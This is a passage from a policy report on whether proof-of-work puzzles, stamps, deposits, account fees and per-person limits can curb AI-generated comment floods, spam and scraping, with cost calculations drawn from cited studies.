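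Treating effort as evidence also created a bias that AI may reduce, because writing a comment is harder for some people than for others. A parent with two jobs and poor English might care intensely and still not write, while a retired lawyer with a mild opinion sends four pages. Companies have always paid attorneys to draft their comments, as Mendelson points out, and agencies treat the views in them as the companies' own.

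In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and readers rated the comments written with it higher in quality. The model did not improve the writers' understanding of the policy, which still depended mainly on their education. Language models therefore make commenting more accessible, but an official can no longer take a well-written comment as a sign that its author understands the policy.

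Officials who respond with suspicion may hurt the people who gain most from machine help with writing. One of McCabe's signs of machine writing is language that doesn't fit the named author's education or background. A reader who applies that test will trust a polished letter from a lawyer but distrust the same letter from a cleaner, who needed the help more.

### What identity checks can and cannot restore

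An agency could require proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human. This would have stopped the student who submitted 7.7 million comments and the lead generators who used other people's names. It would not stop a real constituent from sending a chatbot's essay every morning.

Checks also discourage some genuine commenters. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that fees and similar hurdles mostly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. If 1,000 residents would comment on a rule and a login requirement put off a fifth of them, the agency would lose 200 real comments. That loss is worth accepting to stop 20,000 forgeries but not to stop 85, and the agency has to decide before it knows how many are coming.

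The Administrative Conference recommended milder measures. It said agencies should use a CAPTCHA or something similar, and let people ask for the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. The CAPTCHA advice is now outdated because, as Schmitz and colleagues note, these tests no longer reliably tell people from machines.

### Who loses most

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand on government services, from 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Most came from ordinary people acting in good faith, and 87 percent involved AI-written text. The cases can't show how much of any surge AI caused. By Marcum and Paine's count, comments on American federal rules rose from an average of 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 a year in 2008–2015, long before chatbots.

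Courts and tax offices had some of the most serious problems, because each filing can be worth money to the sender and often requires an official to process it. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. In these offices, the effort of filing served less as evidence than as a limit on the number of claims. A judge who receives more claims can still decide each on its merits, given enough time.

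When letters no longer take much effort to write, legislators and small local boards lose more information than federal agencies do. A federal agency has to respond to arguments and often has staff and software to sort them. A city council or an air board also wants to know how strongly residents feel, and rarely has the money for a survey. If it normally hears from five people, 85 letters look like widespread opposition. It would also struggle to check a large volume of messages, because reading 20,000 emails for two minutes each would take one employee about four months.

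Authorities in Germany and Japan that couldn't read every consultation response dismissed some in batches, and Japan also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Britain has tried AI tools that summarize the sentiment of responses. According to *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), American agencies increasingly use language models for the same work. Summaries spare officials from reading every letter, but officials still can't tell from a summary of 3,100 chatbot letters about the library which hundred residents would have given up an evening to write.

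Attending a public meeting still takes an evening. About 250 people attended the Los Angeles board's meeting in person or online, and board members could question them. Attendance is harder to fake than an email, although an organization can pay people to attend. Relying on it also favors residents who are free that day.

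## Proof of work: making senders spend computing time

Attending a public meeting takes each resident an evening, although nobody designed that requirement to filter opinions. Premise 6 is that a deliberately chosen friction can restore the old limit on volume while imposing a burden ordinary users accept. One candidate is proof of work, which requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. Computer scientists proposed it against junk email in 1992 and have since calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

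### The puzzle

Dwork and Naor (1992) wrote *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* after one of them came back from a short vacation to 241 messages. They proposed that, to send an email, the sender's computer would have to find an answer that takes, say, ten seconds to work out and a hundredth of a second to check. They did not want to charge money for email, because a note between friends would then cost something like a stamp.

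One of their examples uses square roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a large prime matters. Finding a root for a 1,024-bit prime takes about a thousand multiplications, but checking it takes only one. Solving many puzzles must also take as much computation per puzzle as solving one, or bulk mailers could spend less computing time on each message.

The sender computes the puzzle's answer from the text, the time and the recipient's address, so an answer for one recipient is useless for the next. The recipient's mail program discards any message with a wrong answer or an old time. Dwork and Naor allowed two exemptions. Each user would keep a list of frequent correspondents who would not have to solve puzzles, and a central authority would hold a secret shortcut that let it approve bulk mailings, such as conference announcements, for a fee.

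*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler scheme that needs no central authority, which Adam Back invented in 1997 without knowing of this work. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. Changing one character of the text changes the whole number, so the only known way to get a number with a particular pattern is to keep trying different texts.

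1. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date and a random string.
2. It adds a nonce, a number that it can change freely, and hashes the whole line.
3. If the result does not start with enough zeros, it changes the nonce and hashes again.
4. Once the result has enough zeros, the line goes out with the email.
5. The recipient's computer hashes the line once, checks the zeros, the address and the date, and looks the line up in a list of those already used.

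If the rule requires 20 binary zeros, about one result in a million qualifies, so the sender needs about a million tries on average. Each extra zero doubles that average, while checking still takes a single hash. Because the search is random, about 5 percent of puzzles take more than three times the average.

Back points out that an attacker could spend a year computing answers that are all dated for the same day. If each puzzle took 40 seconds, 100 machines could stockpile more than six million answers in the month before an election. Back proposes requiring the line to include something nobody can know in advance, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

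### How hard it would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* how long the puzzle must take to stop spam and whether honest senders could tolerate it. Their first version contained an arithmetic mistake, so they published corrected figures in version 0.2 that September.

They first estimated how many emails an ordinary user sends. The world sent about 72 billion emails a day in 2004, and 65 percent were spam. That left 25 billion legitimate emails for some 260 million computers, or nearly 100 each. They exempted mailing lists, which accounted for about 40 percent of the legitimate emails, because a list cannot solve a puzzle for every subscriber. That left about 60 emails a day per computer.

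Laurie and Clayton's first calculation assumes that spammers buy their own machines. A $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and a connection bring the total to at most $1. They allowed the spammer another $1 a day per machine as pay. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents an email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if a puzzle made spam scarce. At 0.1 cents, a machine must send 2,000 emails a day to earn $2. A puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds limits it to that number, and a longer puzzle makes spam unprofitable.

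An ordinary user needs 60, so the headroom is 2,000 / 60, or 33. But spammers would buy fast machines, while everyone else would use what they already own. A puzzle that takes ten seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time could take an hour on a handheld organizer. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) narrowed the gap with a puzzle whose solving time depends mainly on how fast a computer fetches data from memory. It took only about four times as long on a cheap set-top box as on a workstation. That difference would cut the headroom from 33 to about 8.

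Their second calculation assumes that spammers hijack other people's machines, as most spammers already did. To cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, proof of work would have to limit each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails a day.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per machine per day | 2,000 emails | 250 emails |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
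| Headroom | 33, or 8 after allowing for speed | 4 |
| Real senders over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Real senders over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

The last two rows come from one day's records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more. The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch on a computer, send a batch of email and switch it off. Even an average sender would need 43 minutes of computing a day at the lower setting and almost six hours at the higher one.

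Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was infeasible, because it would work only if there were a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest and abusive senders. They probably overestimated what a spam email earns. The Storm pharmacy campaign brought in about 0.0008 cents per email, and at that rate a puzzle of less than a second would have made spam unprofitable for a spammer who bought machines. But Storm ran on hijacked computers, and their second calculation, which covers such machines, does not depend on what spam earns.

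### Charging suspects more

In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) accepted that giving every sender the same puzzle would fail, and proposed setting the difficulty by the sender's reputation. In their main example, a sender with a clean record solves a 10-second puzzle for each email. New senders, and anyone whose email a filter has just flagged as spam, must solve a 350-second puzzle for each of their next 14 emails.

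They simulated this with a filter that catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds on each email and honest senders 52. The honest figure is easy to reproduce. Between one false alarm and the next, an honest sender gets about 99 emails through at the low price and pays the high price for 14, so the average is

(14 × 350 + 99 × 10) / 113 = 52 seconds.

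About 43 of those 52 seconds come from the filter's mistakes. Liu and Camp considered roughly 50 seconds tolerable because they relied on the uncorrected first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper. By the corrected figures, 52 seconds is slightly worse for honest senders than the 43-second puzzle that would obstruct 5 percent of them by the hour. But the scheme limits hijacked machines to about 250 emails a day, which a uniform puzzle could do only by obstructing 13 percent of honest senders.

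Most of the effect here comes from the reputation system. Liu and Camp also tested reducing the lower computing requirement to zero, and concede that users would then either face a very high requirement or be on a whitelist. A mail provider that can identify 99 percent of spam could delete it instead of requiring computation.

Requiring a puzzle is a milder penalty than deleting an email, so a spam filter's mistakes do less harm. Gardner-Stephen (2007) makes this case in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, for a scheme that keeps no reputation records and demands about an hour of computing for each email the filter flags as suspicious. Nobody would delete an email that was only 5 percent likely to be spam, but delaying it is reasonable. If the filter is right 99.9 percent of the time, honest senders would spend an average of 3.6 seconds of computing per email, a thousandth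 of what spammers spend. At an hour per email, ten million hijacked computers could still deliver 240 million spam messages a day, ten times the total that Gardner-Stephen gives.

Email providers never widely adopted proof-of-work puzzles. The spam filter SpamAssassin gave credit for valid Hashcash stamps for years, but its developers removed the feature in 2019.

### What a puzzle would cost a propagandist

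An operator posting AI-written comments would pay for computing time just as a spammer would. At Laurie and Clayton's price of $1 a day for a machine, about 4 cents an hour, a 43-second puzzle costs 0.05 cents and a 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents. That price dates from 2004, and at half that price each puzzle would cost half as much.

| Campaign | Messages | Cost of 43-second puzzles | Cost of 346-second puzzles | Cost of the campaign itself |
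|---|---|---|---|---|
| California student's net neutrality comments | 7.7 million | $3,850 | $30,800 | about $3,000, if the script took 100 hours |
| Broadband for America's fake comments | 8.5 million | $4,250 | $34,000 | $4.2 million |
| Musser's AI campaign with human review | 10 million | $5,000 | $40,000 | $1.34 million |
| Social Design Agency's claimed bot comments | 33.9 million | $17,000 | $136,000 | unknown |

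The puzzle would probably have stopped the student, whose single computer would have needed more than ten years to solve the shorter version 7.7 million times. It would have raised the industry group's costs by 0.1 percent. The Social Design Agency could have solved the puzzles it needed with about 140 machines running for the four months. Such a puzzle therefore deters amateurs but hardly affects anyone with a budget, including the sponsors who cause most concern.

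A harder puzzle could in principle restore the full labor cost of a post. Musser put the average cost of a human-written post at 44 cents, which buys about 11 hours of computing at 4 cents an hour. A computer running day and night could then publish 2.3 posts a day. Someone who comments five times a day would need more than twice that, so the rule would restrict ordinary users before it priced out the operator. Proof of work looked more promising for email in Laurie and Clayton's first calculation because a spam email earned at most 0.1 cents, while a troll farm paid 440 times as much for a post. An operator that controlled a million hijacked machines could still publish more than two million posts a day without paying for any of the computing.

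Reputation helps less with political posts than with email. Liu and Camp found that punishing a sender for several messages can make up for a weak filter. If a flagged sender had to do 410 seconds of work on each of ten messages, and 10 seconds on any other message, a filter that caught only 30 percent of spam would still make spammers spend an average of 334 seconds a message. But the same rule also makes each false alarm more burdensome. If the filter flagged 10 percent of honest posts, which is plausible when a paid commentator and a sincere supporter write the same sentences, honest users would spend an average of 220 seconds a post.

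A platform could require puzzles only from new accounts, whose lack of history is easy to verify. Under Liu and Camp's rule, a newcomer's first 14 messages would take 82 minutes of computing. That would cost an operator less than 6 cents an account, compared with 10 cents for the phone code that X already requires. An operator could also avoid the puzzles by buying older accounts.

### Who has to wait

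Computing time costs a person more than it costs an operator, because the person has to wait for the computer. For someone who values an hour at $20, a 43-second wait is worth 24 cents, almost 500 times what the operator pays for the machine time.

A Hashcash line contains the recipient and the date but not the message, so a phone could shorten the wait by starting on the puzzle as soon as its owner began to write. Dwork and Naor's version includes the text, so the phone can't start until the message is finished. This delays the phone, but it stops an operator from preparing answers before deciding what to say.

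The phone would also be slower. A server can run a program written for speed, while a phone usually runs the puzzle inside a web page, with a smaller processor and on battery power. Manufacturers also sell cryptocurrency-mining chips that compute some hash functions about a thousand times faster than a home computer. Memory-bound puzzles narrow these gaps but do not close them. As machines improve, designers must keep raising the difficulty, and each increase makes the puzzles take longer on old phones.

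### Puzzles against web scrapers

Proof of work came back into use in 2025, mainly to protect websites from programs that copy pages in bulk, many of them to train AI models. A well-known example is Techaro's *Anubis*, a free program that checks visitors' browsers before letting them into a website. It sends the browser a short text, and the browser must find a number that, when added to the text, produces a hash starting with a set number of zeros. Its developers credit Hashcash in the notice that visitors see, such as AK Press's *Making sure you're not a bot!*.

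Early results were good. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that only about 3.2 percent of requests got through after GNOME, a free software project, installed Anubis on its code-sharing site. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up. In *Impact of Bots*, Duke University Libraries announced a rollout starting in June 2025 and explained that the puzzle runs as JavaScript, code inside a web page that bots tend to be unable to execute. That November, Brucker (2025) reported in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis greatly reduced server load, but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them.

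By August, scrapers hitting the code-hosting site Codeberg had learned to solve Anubis puzzles, according to a news report that Andy (2025) passed on to a Debian mailing list. Ryabitsev-Prime, who administers the Linux kernel's code archive, found bots solving puzzles of difficulty 5, which require five leading zeros in hexadecimal notation. Each extra zero multiplies the work by 16, and difficulty 6 would have left the site usable "only to extremely patient people." One user replied that a laptop had once needed more than three minutes to get in. On GNOME's site, phone users could face waits of about two minutes, according to Fudzilla.

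The kernel archive still uses Anubis, which removes about 45 percent of the traffic when combined with an analysis of suspicious requests. That reduction is much smaller than one would expect from GNOME's first figures. Ryabitsev-Prime estimates that about 7 million bot requests a day still get through and take up a third of the servers' capacity.

The computing Anubis requires is too small to explain why it stopped so many scrapers at first. A puzzle at the default difficulty of 4 takes about 65,000 tries. In *Anubis*, published in August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a free Google server, making about two million tries a second, would solve one in a thirtieth of a second. One solution also gives a browser a week's access to a site, whereas Hashcash requires a new puzzle for every message. Ormandy estimated that a week's access to all of the roughly 11,500 sites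 that might be running Anubis would take six minutes of computing.

The same server would need half a second at difficulty 5 and eight seconds at difficulty 6. If the kernel archive required a difficulty-6 puzzle for each of those 7 million requests, instead of one a week, the scrapers would need about 650 machines running all day. That might deter some scrapers, but people would have to wait before every page.

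The evidence suggests that Anubis mainly stopped programs that could not run a web page's code. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues set up websites behind different defenses and sent 12 kinds of automated visitor to them in January and February 2026. Anubis blocked all three simple scrapers, which download pages without running their code, but let through all three tools that control a real browser by script and all six AI agents that browse the web from written instructions. A CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo stopped all the scripted browsers and most of the agents, although two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every defense in the test.

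Designers still propose small puzzles as one layer of protection among several. *NGCaptcha* (2025) adds a puzzle that takes one to two seconds before an image test, and argues that this would burden a large campaign considerably even if a botnet solved each puzzle in half a second. At $1 a day per machine, a million half-second puzzles would cost about $6, so the image test would have to provide nearly all the protection.

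Anubis has moved toward Liu and Camp's idea. Its *Challenge Configuration* shows how an administrator can give each visitor a suspicion score, let the least suspicious in without a puzzle and make the others do more. Anubis' developers call the puzzle a "good enough" placeholder while they work on recognizing automated browsers by technical quirks, such as how they draw fonts. Fayolle and colleagues found that such quirks, combined with network data, distinguished every agent they tested from a person, and that agents that tried to hide were often easier to spot.

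## Charging money: stamps, deposits and paid accounts

A charge in money, unlike a computing puzzle, costs an operator and an ordinary user the same, and whoever collects it can spend it.

A stamp is a fee for each message, regardless of its content. The mail provider or platform usually keeps the money, though some proposals give the recipient a share. A deposit, or bond, is money that the sender gets back unless the recipient objects, in which case most designs give it to the recipient. An account fee is a charge for opening or keeping an account, regardless of how much it posts. The platform keeps the fee.

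### Why email never got stamps

Bill Gates once suggested charging a penny or less per email, which people who send a few messages a day would hardly notice. The charge would have made spam unprofitable for most spammers. At a penny each, a million emails would have cost $10,000 to send, while the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign brought in $7.86 in sales per million.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) describes an experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which charging for email made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. Charging per message had a larger effect than a flat fee for access. But recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading, so stamps may limit volume without restoring the information that recipients once got from a sender's effort.

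Collecting the money was the harder problem. In *How much money is there in e-postage?* (2005), John Levine, a longtime critic of email postage, assumed 100 billion emails a day. Of these, 80 billion were spam whose senders would not pay, and 10 billion came from known correspondents who would not need to. The other 10 billion, at a cent each, would raise $100 million a day. If mail providers kept 90 percent, the bank running the system would have $10 million a day to check both the paid stamps and the fake ones on spam. That is about a hundredth of a cent per message, and any mistake would cost somebody money.

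Postage would also have given criminals something to steal. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), Levine expected fake banks to issue worthless stamps and scammers to trick people into sending mail so that they could collect the postage. Directing the payments would also have required a reliable way to prove who had sent a message, and email had no workable one at the time. Levine argued that once it did, providers could judge senders by their reputation, as they now do, and skip the payments.

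Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo adopted a limited version for commercial senders, who could buy a certificate that got their mail past the filters. Senders would lose the certificate if recipients complained. This rule could penalize honest senders for mail their readers had requested, because people tired of a newsletter often reported it as spam instead of unsubscribing.

### A deposit that the recipient can keep

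Loder and colleagues wanted to charge only for unwanted messages. In their design, called an attention bond, each recipient publishes the amount a stranger must deposit to send them a message. The mail system destroys a stranger's message if it arrives without the deposit. After reading a message, the recipient either releases the deposit or keeps it. Known senders don't have to make a deposit.

Suppose Ana asks strangers for a 10-cent deposit to email her. An old classmate writes to her, and her mail provider checks the deposit and delivers the message. Ana returns the 10 cents and adds the classmate to her list of known senders, who don't need a deposit. A pill seller who writes to Ana and 999,999 other people with the same rule must deposit $100,000, and loses $99,000 if 99 percent of them keep the money.

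A sender's expected cost is therefore

p × φ,

where φ is the deposit and p is the chance that the recipient keeps it. A sender who expects to be welcome has a p close to zero. At Storm's revenue of $7.86 per million emails, a 10-cent deposit would cause a loss if more than about one recipient in 13,000 kept it, even if the pills cost nothing to supply.

Attention bonds can do better than a filter that never makes a mistake, because a deposit can pay recipients for their time. If reading a sales pitch costs Ana 5 cents' worth of attention, that filter would block it. If the seller attaches a 10-cent deposit that Ana can keep, she gains 5 cents by reading the pitch, and a seller who values the contact at 50 cents gains 40 cents.

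Recipients might ask for too much, however. Loder and colleagues show that when the values of messages are evenly spread, a self-interested recipient who always keeps the deposit would set it at

½ (S − R).

Here S is the most that any sender gains from contact, and R is the average value of a message to the recipient, after subtracting the cost of reading it. If senders' gains range from nothing to $1 and the average message leaves the recipient 20 cents worse off, the recipient asks for a deposit of 60 cents. A 20-cent deposit, which covers the recipient's loss, would be best for both sides together. Senders would withhold 20 percent of their messages at 20 cents and 60 percent at 60 cents. Paying forfeited deposits to a charity would remove the recipient's motive to overcharge, but recipients would no longer be paid for their time.

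Critics raised more practical problems. Levine noted that PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day in 2008. Even if only one email in a hundred needed a deposit, the system would have to process roughly a thousand times as many payments. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that hijacked computers might make the scheme infeasible, presumably because a spammer could spend the owner's money. A company called Vanquish patented a similar technique. One message in a 2014 mailing-list argument that included Shein described it as "a complete failure."

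Deposits would be harder still to apply to influence operations. Loder and colleagues designed them for messages from one person to another, but a political post can have thousands of readers. If any reader could claim the deposit, opponents could make it expensive to post a sincere but unpopular opinion. If only followers could claim it, propagandists would usually get their money back when their readers already agreed with them, as most of the Internet Research Agency's readers probably did.

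### What a stamp would have to cost

To restore the old labor cap, a stamp would have to make a machine-written post as expensive as a human-written one, which cost 44 cents on average. If an operator posts AI text without review, the stamp would have to cost nearly that much. If people review the drafts, a post already costs about 13 cents, so the stamp would have to cost 31 cents.

In the labor-cap formula, a stamp adds to k, the non-labor cost of a message. The table shows what different stamps would cost a person who posts ten times a day and an operator who publishes ten million posts. It also shows how many messages the small public relations firm from the earlier example could send if its writing were free. The firm has $15,000 to spend and pays 10 cents a message for everything except writing.

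| Stamp | Yearly cost to the person | Messages the firm can send | Cost of ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 150,000 | $0 |
| 1 cent | $36.50 | 136,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 cents | $365 | 75,000 | $1 million |
| 44 cents | $1,606 | 28,000 | $4.4 million |

The firm could send 30,000 messages with human writers, so the 44-cent stamp cancels the whole gain from AI. An active user would also pay about $1,600 a year, and most people would stop posting long before they had spent that much. At one cent per post, the ten-million-post campaign would cost less than 1 percent of what Project Lakhta spent in 2017. At 44 cents, it would cost more than a third of that budget, which might restrain Lakhta but would not stop a government that considered the campaign important.

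A one-cent stamp would still deter people who send huge numbers of messages on a small budget. The California student who submitted 7.7 million net neutrality comments would have owed $77,000. The cost of posting ten million crude comments would rise from about $56,000, for accounts and text, to $156,000. But the stamp would have added only 2 percent to what Broadband for America spent on its fake comments.

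A price per message would also do little against operators who need few messages. At one cent each, the Bangladeshi operator who generated 300 fake news stories would have owed $3. Storm-1516 publishes about one invented story a week, and the people who spread it would pay for their own stamps.

Platforms that sold stamps would also earn money from every fake post. Meta already received at least $455,000 for the Social Design Agency's advertisements, and stamp sales would give platforms a similar reason not to investigate their biggest customers.

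### A dollar a year on X

X began testing an account fee on October 17, 2023. X's *Not A Bot* (2023) explains that people opening accounts on the web in New Zealand and the Philippines had to verify a phone number and then pay $1 a year to post, like, reply or repost. Those who did not pay could still read, watch videos and follow other accounts. According to Fortune (2023), X said the fee was meant to combat spam and bots and was "not a profit driver."

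An operator could easily avoid the test's fee by using the mobile app, registering in another country or buying an older account. Existing accounts were exempt, and The Conversation noted that the plan covered only the browser version of X.

X said it would share the results soon. In 2024 Social Media Today reported signs that X would extend the charge to all new users, and doubted this would stop bots. Later market prices suggest the fee never affected sellers of fake accounts much. In late 2025 a ready-made X account cost about 1.3 euro cents. A seller who had paid a dollar for each account would lose money at that price, although some of the accounts may have been older than the fee.

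If everyone had needed to pay, the fee could have mattered more than its size suggests. An account that posts 20 times a day for a year spreads the dollar over 7,300 posts, about a hundredth of a cent each. If the platform removes the account after 20 posts, the fee comes to 5 cents a post. If it removes the account after two, the fee is 50 cents a post, more than a troll farm paid its writers. The faster the platform finds an operator's accounts, the more the operator pays per post, while an ordinary user still pays a dollar a year unless the platform removes them by mistake and they have to pay again.

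X, then called Twitter, also began selling its blue check mark in November 2022, for $8 a month. The mark had meant that Twitter had confirmed who ran an account, but now buyers only had to pay. Within days impostors were using it to pose as companies and celebrities, and one posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended the impostors and stopped selling the mark, then brought it back in December with a review of each account.

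The fee failed as a test of identity because one convincing false announcement was worth far more than $8 to the person who made it. A funded operator could also easily afford it. A thousand personas with check marks would cost $96,000 a year, again under 1 percent of Lakhta's spending, and X would rank their replies above those of nonsubscribers.

### Journals that charge to submit

Academic journals face a similar problem, because AI has made papers easier to write while editors and referees still have to read them. Many journals charged for submissions before AI. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) checked 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged authors a fee, with a median of $143. Among the top 50 journals, 68 percent charged, compared with 2 percent of the bottom 50.

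Some journals now cite AI as a reason for charging submission fees. Submissions to the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management nearly doubled after generative AI became widely available, according to *JPAM Membership Requirement*, a notice from APPAM, the association behind the journal. The journal decided to charge $100 a paper, or $40 for students, and also cited rising costs and falling royalties. Association members can submit any number of papers without the fee. Anyone planning to submit several papers can therefore join and pay nothing extra for each one, so for them the charge works like an account fee.

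California Management Review introduced a fee of $75 to $150 on September 1, 2026. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that the journal's limits on submissions had not been enough. The fee is too recent for anyone to know whether it works.

Fourie explains that even a large fall in submissions at one journal might not help the profession, because authors put off by a fee can send the same paper to a free journal, whose referees then have to read it. Fees reduce the total work only if authors give up sooner or choose journals that use fewer referees. An influence operation could likewise respond to a stamp by moving to a platform that does not charge, although it would lose its intended audience on the first.

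Fourie also points out that a fee selects the authors who most want to publish, not necessarily those with the best papers. A fee on posts would work the same way, because a government that wants to unsettle a neighbor may value a message far more than a citizen with a sincere complaint does.

### Deposits on bug reports

Software projects that pay rewards for reports of security flaws have a better case for deposits, since an expert can usually tell whether a report is right. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program curl, estimated that about 20 percent of the reports curl received that year were worthless AI "slop." Only about 5 percent of all reports described real flaws. Each report took three or four volunteers half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

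Bram Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* proposes a deposit of about $100, refunded to anyone who made an honest effort. Curl's figures suggest that this would be enough to deter guessing. The project had paid just over $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each, so a person whose reports are right 5 percent of the time can expect about $55 per report when submission is free. If the project kept the $100 deposit on every wrong report, that person would lose an average of about $40 per report. Any deposit above roughly $58 would make guessing at that success rate unprofitable.

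The refunds that protect honest reporters would weaken this effect, because somebody has to decide which mistakes were honest. Cohen suggested charging a plain fee instead if those decisions caused too much arguing. He also warned that scammers could set up fake reward programs just to collect the deposits.

Stenberg thought a refundable fee would significantly reduce the number of bad reports but considered it hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, had a system for collecting one. In January 2026 curl suspended its rewards instead, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. This removed the profit from guessing without charging anyone, but it also ended the payments that attracted some skilled researchers. Platforms targeted by influence operations have no similar option, because they do not pay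 the operators.

### Who can afford to speak

The main objection to all these charges is that they fall hardest on people with little money. Levine wrote that a bond of a couple of dollars would be trivial for an American but a large part of a week's spending money for someone at a cybercafe in Ghana, who might not have a bank account. X charged nearly the same dollar amount in the Philippines as in New Zealand, where incomes are much higher. ConJunction's *Submission Fees Are Coming* (2026) makes the same complaint about journals, whose fees hardly affect scholars at well-funded universities.

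Lawford's model shows how easier production can make this worse. Suppose a journal can read an average of two papers per author. Each author has four, which they value at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. Half the authors are well funded, and to the other half each dollar of a fee feels like two. A fee of about $333 would bring in as many papers as the journal can read, a third of them from the poorer half.

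If AI then doubles the supply to eight papers per author, the fee must rise to $500 to keep total submissions the same. Well-funded authors submit their best four papers each. To the poorer authors, the fee feels like $1,000, as much as their best paper could be worth, so they submit nothing. The journal receives as many papers as before, but from only half the authors.

Stamps could put poorly funded political movements at a disadvantage. If 500 volunteers each posted 20 times a day for a month, one-cent stamps would cost them $3,000 in total. A company with the opposing view could easily afford that, but a tenants' group might have to choose between paying for stamps and paying for a lawyer.

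Waivers can soften the charge for people who cannot pay. Of the journals in Fourie's census, 88 reported waivers for authors in low-income countries. The journal Management Science charges $79, according to its *Submission Fee FAQ*, but it waives the fee for any author who cannot pay, without asking for proof, according to *Submission Fee Waivers*. This works among scholars, who sign their papers and have reputations to protect, but a troll farm would claim every waiver. Limiting waivers to certain countries would not stop it, since it could register its accounts in those countries.

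Credits earned through useful work are another possibility. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that a fee won't work as a deterrent if it is too low and will exclude researchers without strong institutional support if it is too high. It proposes that researchers earn points by reviewing other people's papers and spend them on their own submissions. Social network users could earn credits through a task such as checking reported posts, but an AI agent could probably do that too.

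The simplest reply is a free allowance. The *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a fee of $100 per paper for the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026, but waived it when none of a paper's authors had another submission, and promised the proceeds to reviewers. An author who avoided the fee by inventing a new name for each paper would get no credit for the work, but an astroturfer needs invented names anyway and could claim the free allowance under each one.

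Suppose a platform let every account post ten times a day for free and required a one-cent stamp for each post after that. An operator could publish ten million posts in a month without buying stamps by spreading them across about 33,000 accounts. At 10 cents each, the accounts would cost about $3,300, compared with $100,000 for ten million stamps. Prices that rise with volume fail for the same reason. If a platform charged a dollar for an account's hundredth post of the day, the operator would avoid the charge by spreading its posts across more accounts.

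Deposits avoid this problem because each message needs one, whichever account sends it. But they depend on a fair judge, which political posts lack.

Protecting a free allowance would require each account to cost at least as much as the stamps it saves. Ten free posts a day are worth $3 a month, about 30 times the price of an X verification code. If the platform charged every account $3 a month to close that gap, an ordinary user would pay $36 a year, almost exactly what the stamps would have cost without the allowance.

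## Limits on accounts per person and messages per account

A free allowance of posts is of little use while an operator can spread its posts across cheap accounts. A platform that wants posting to stay free therefore has to limit accounts as well as messages. The most that its users can publish in a day is

people × accounts per person × messages per account.

Suppose ten employees of an influence operation want to publish 100,000 comments a day, all written by a language model.

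| Rules | Most they can publish in a day | What 100,000 comments would take |
|---|---|---|
| 20 messages per account, any number of accounts | No maximum | 5,000 accounts, about $500 at 10 cents each |
| One account per person, any number of messages | No maximum | Ten accounts that each post every nine seconds |
| One account per person, 20 messages per account | 200 | 4,990 more people |

If only messages per account are limited, halving the limit would cost the operator another $500 and halve what every honest user may write. If only accounts per person are limited, readers might notice an account that never stops posting, but a government office that receives comments through a web form might not. Only the two limits together hold the operator to a fixed number of messages. A ministry can buy any number of stamps, but under both limits it can send more messages only by paying for more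 people.

The combined limit would have hurt the Internet Research Agency mainly by reducing the number of fake personas it could run. Ninety employees limited to 20 posts a day each could still have published 12,600 a week, far more than the 1,000 or so that its American department published. But if each of them ran six Facebook accounts, as an early quota required, a one-account rule would have cut the number of personas from 540 to 90.

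All of this assumes that a platform can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Most platforms can't, so they count something other than people.

### Phone numbers and SIM farms

Platforms usually use phone numbers as a substitute for proof that each account belongs to a different person. X, for example, requires a unique number from anyone who joins Community Notes, its program for adding corrections to posts. But verification codes are for sale in bulk. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) concludes that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people.

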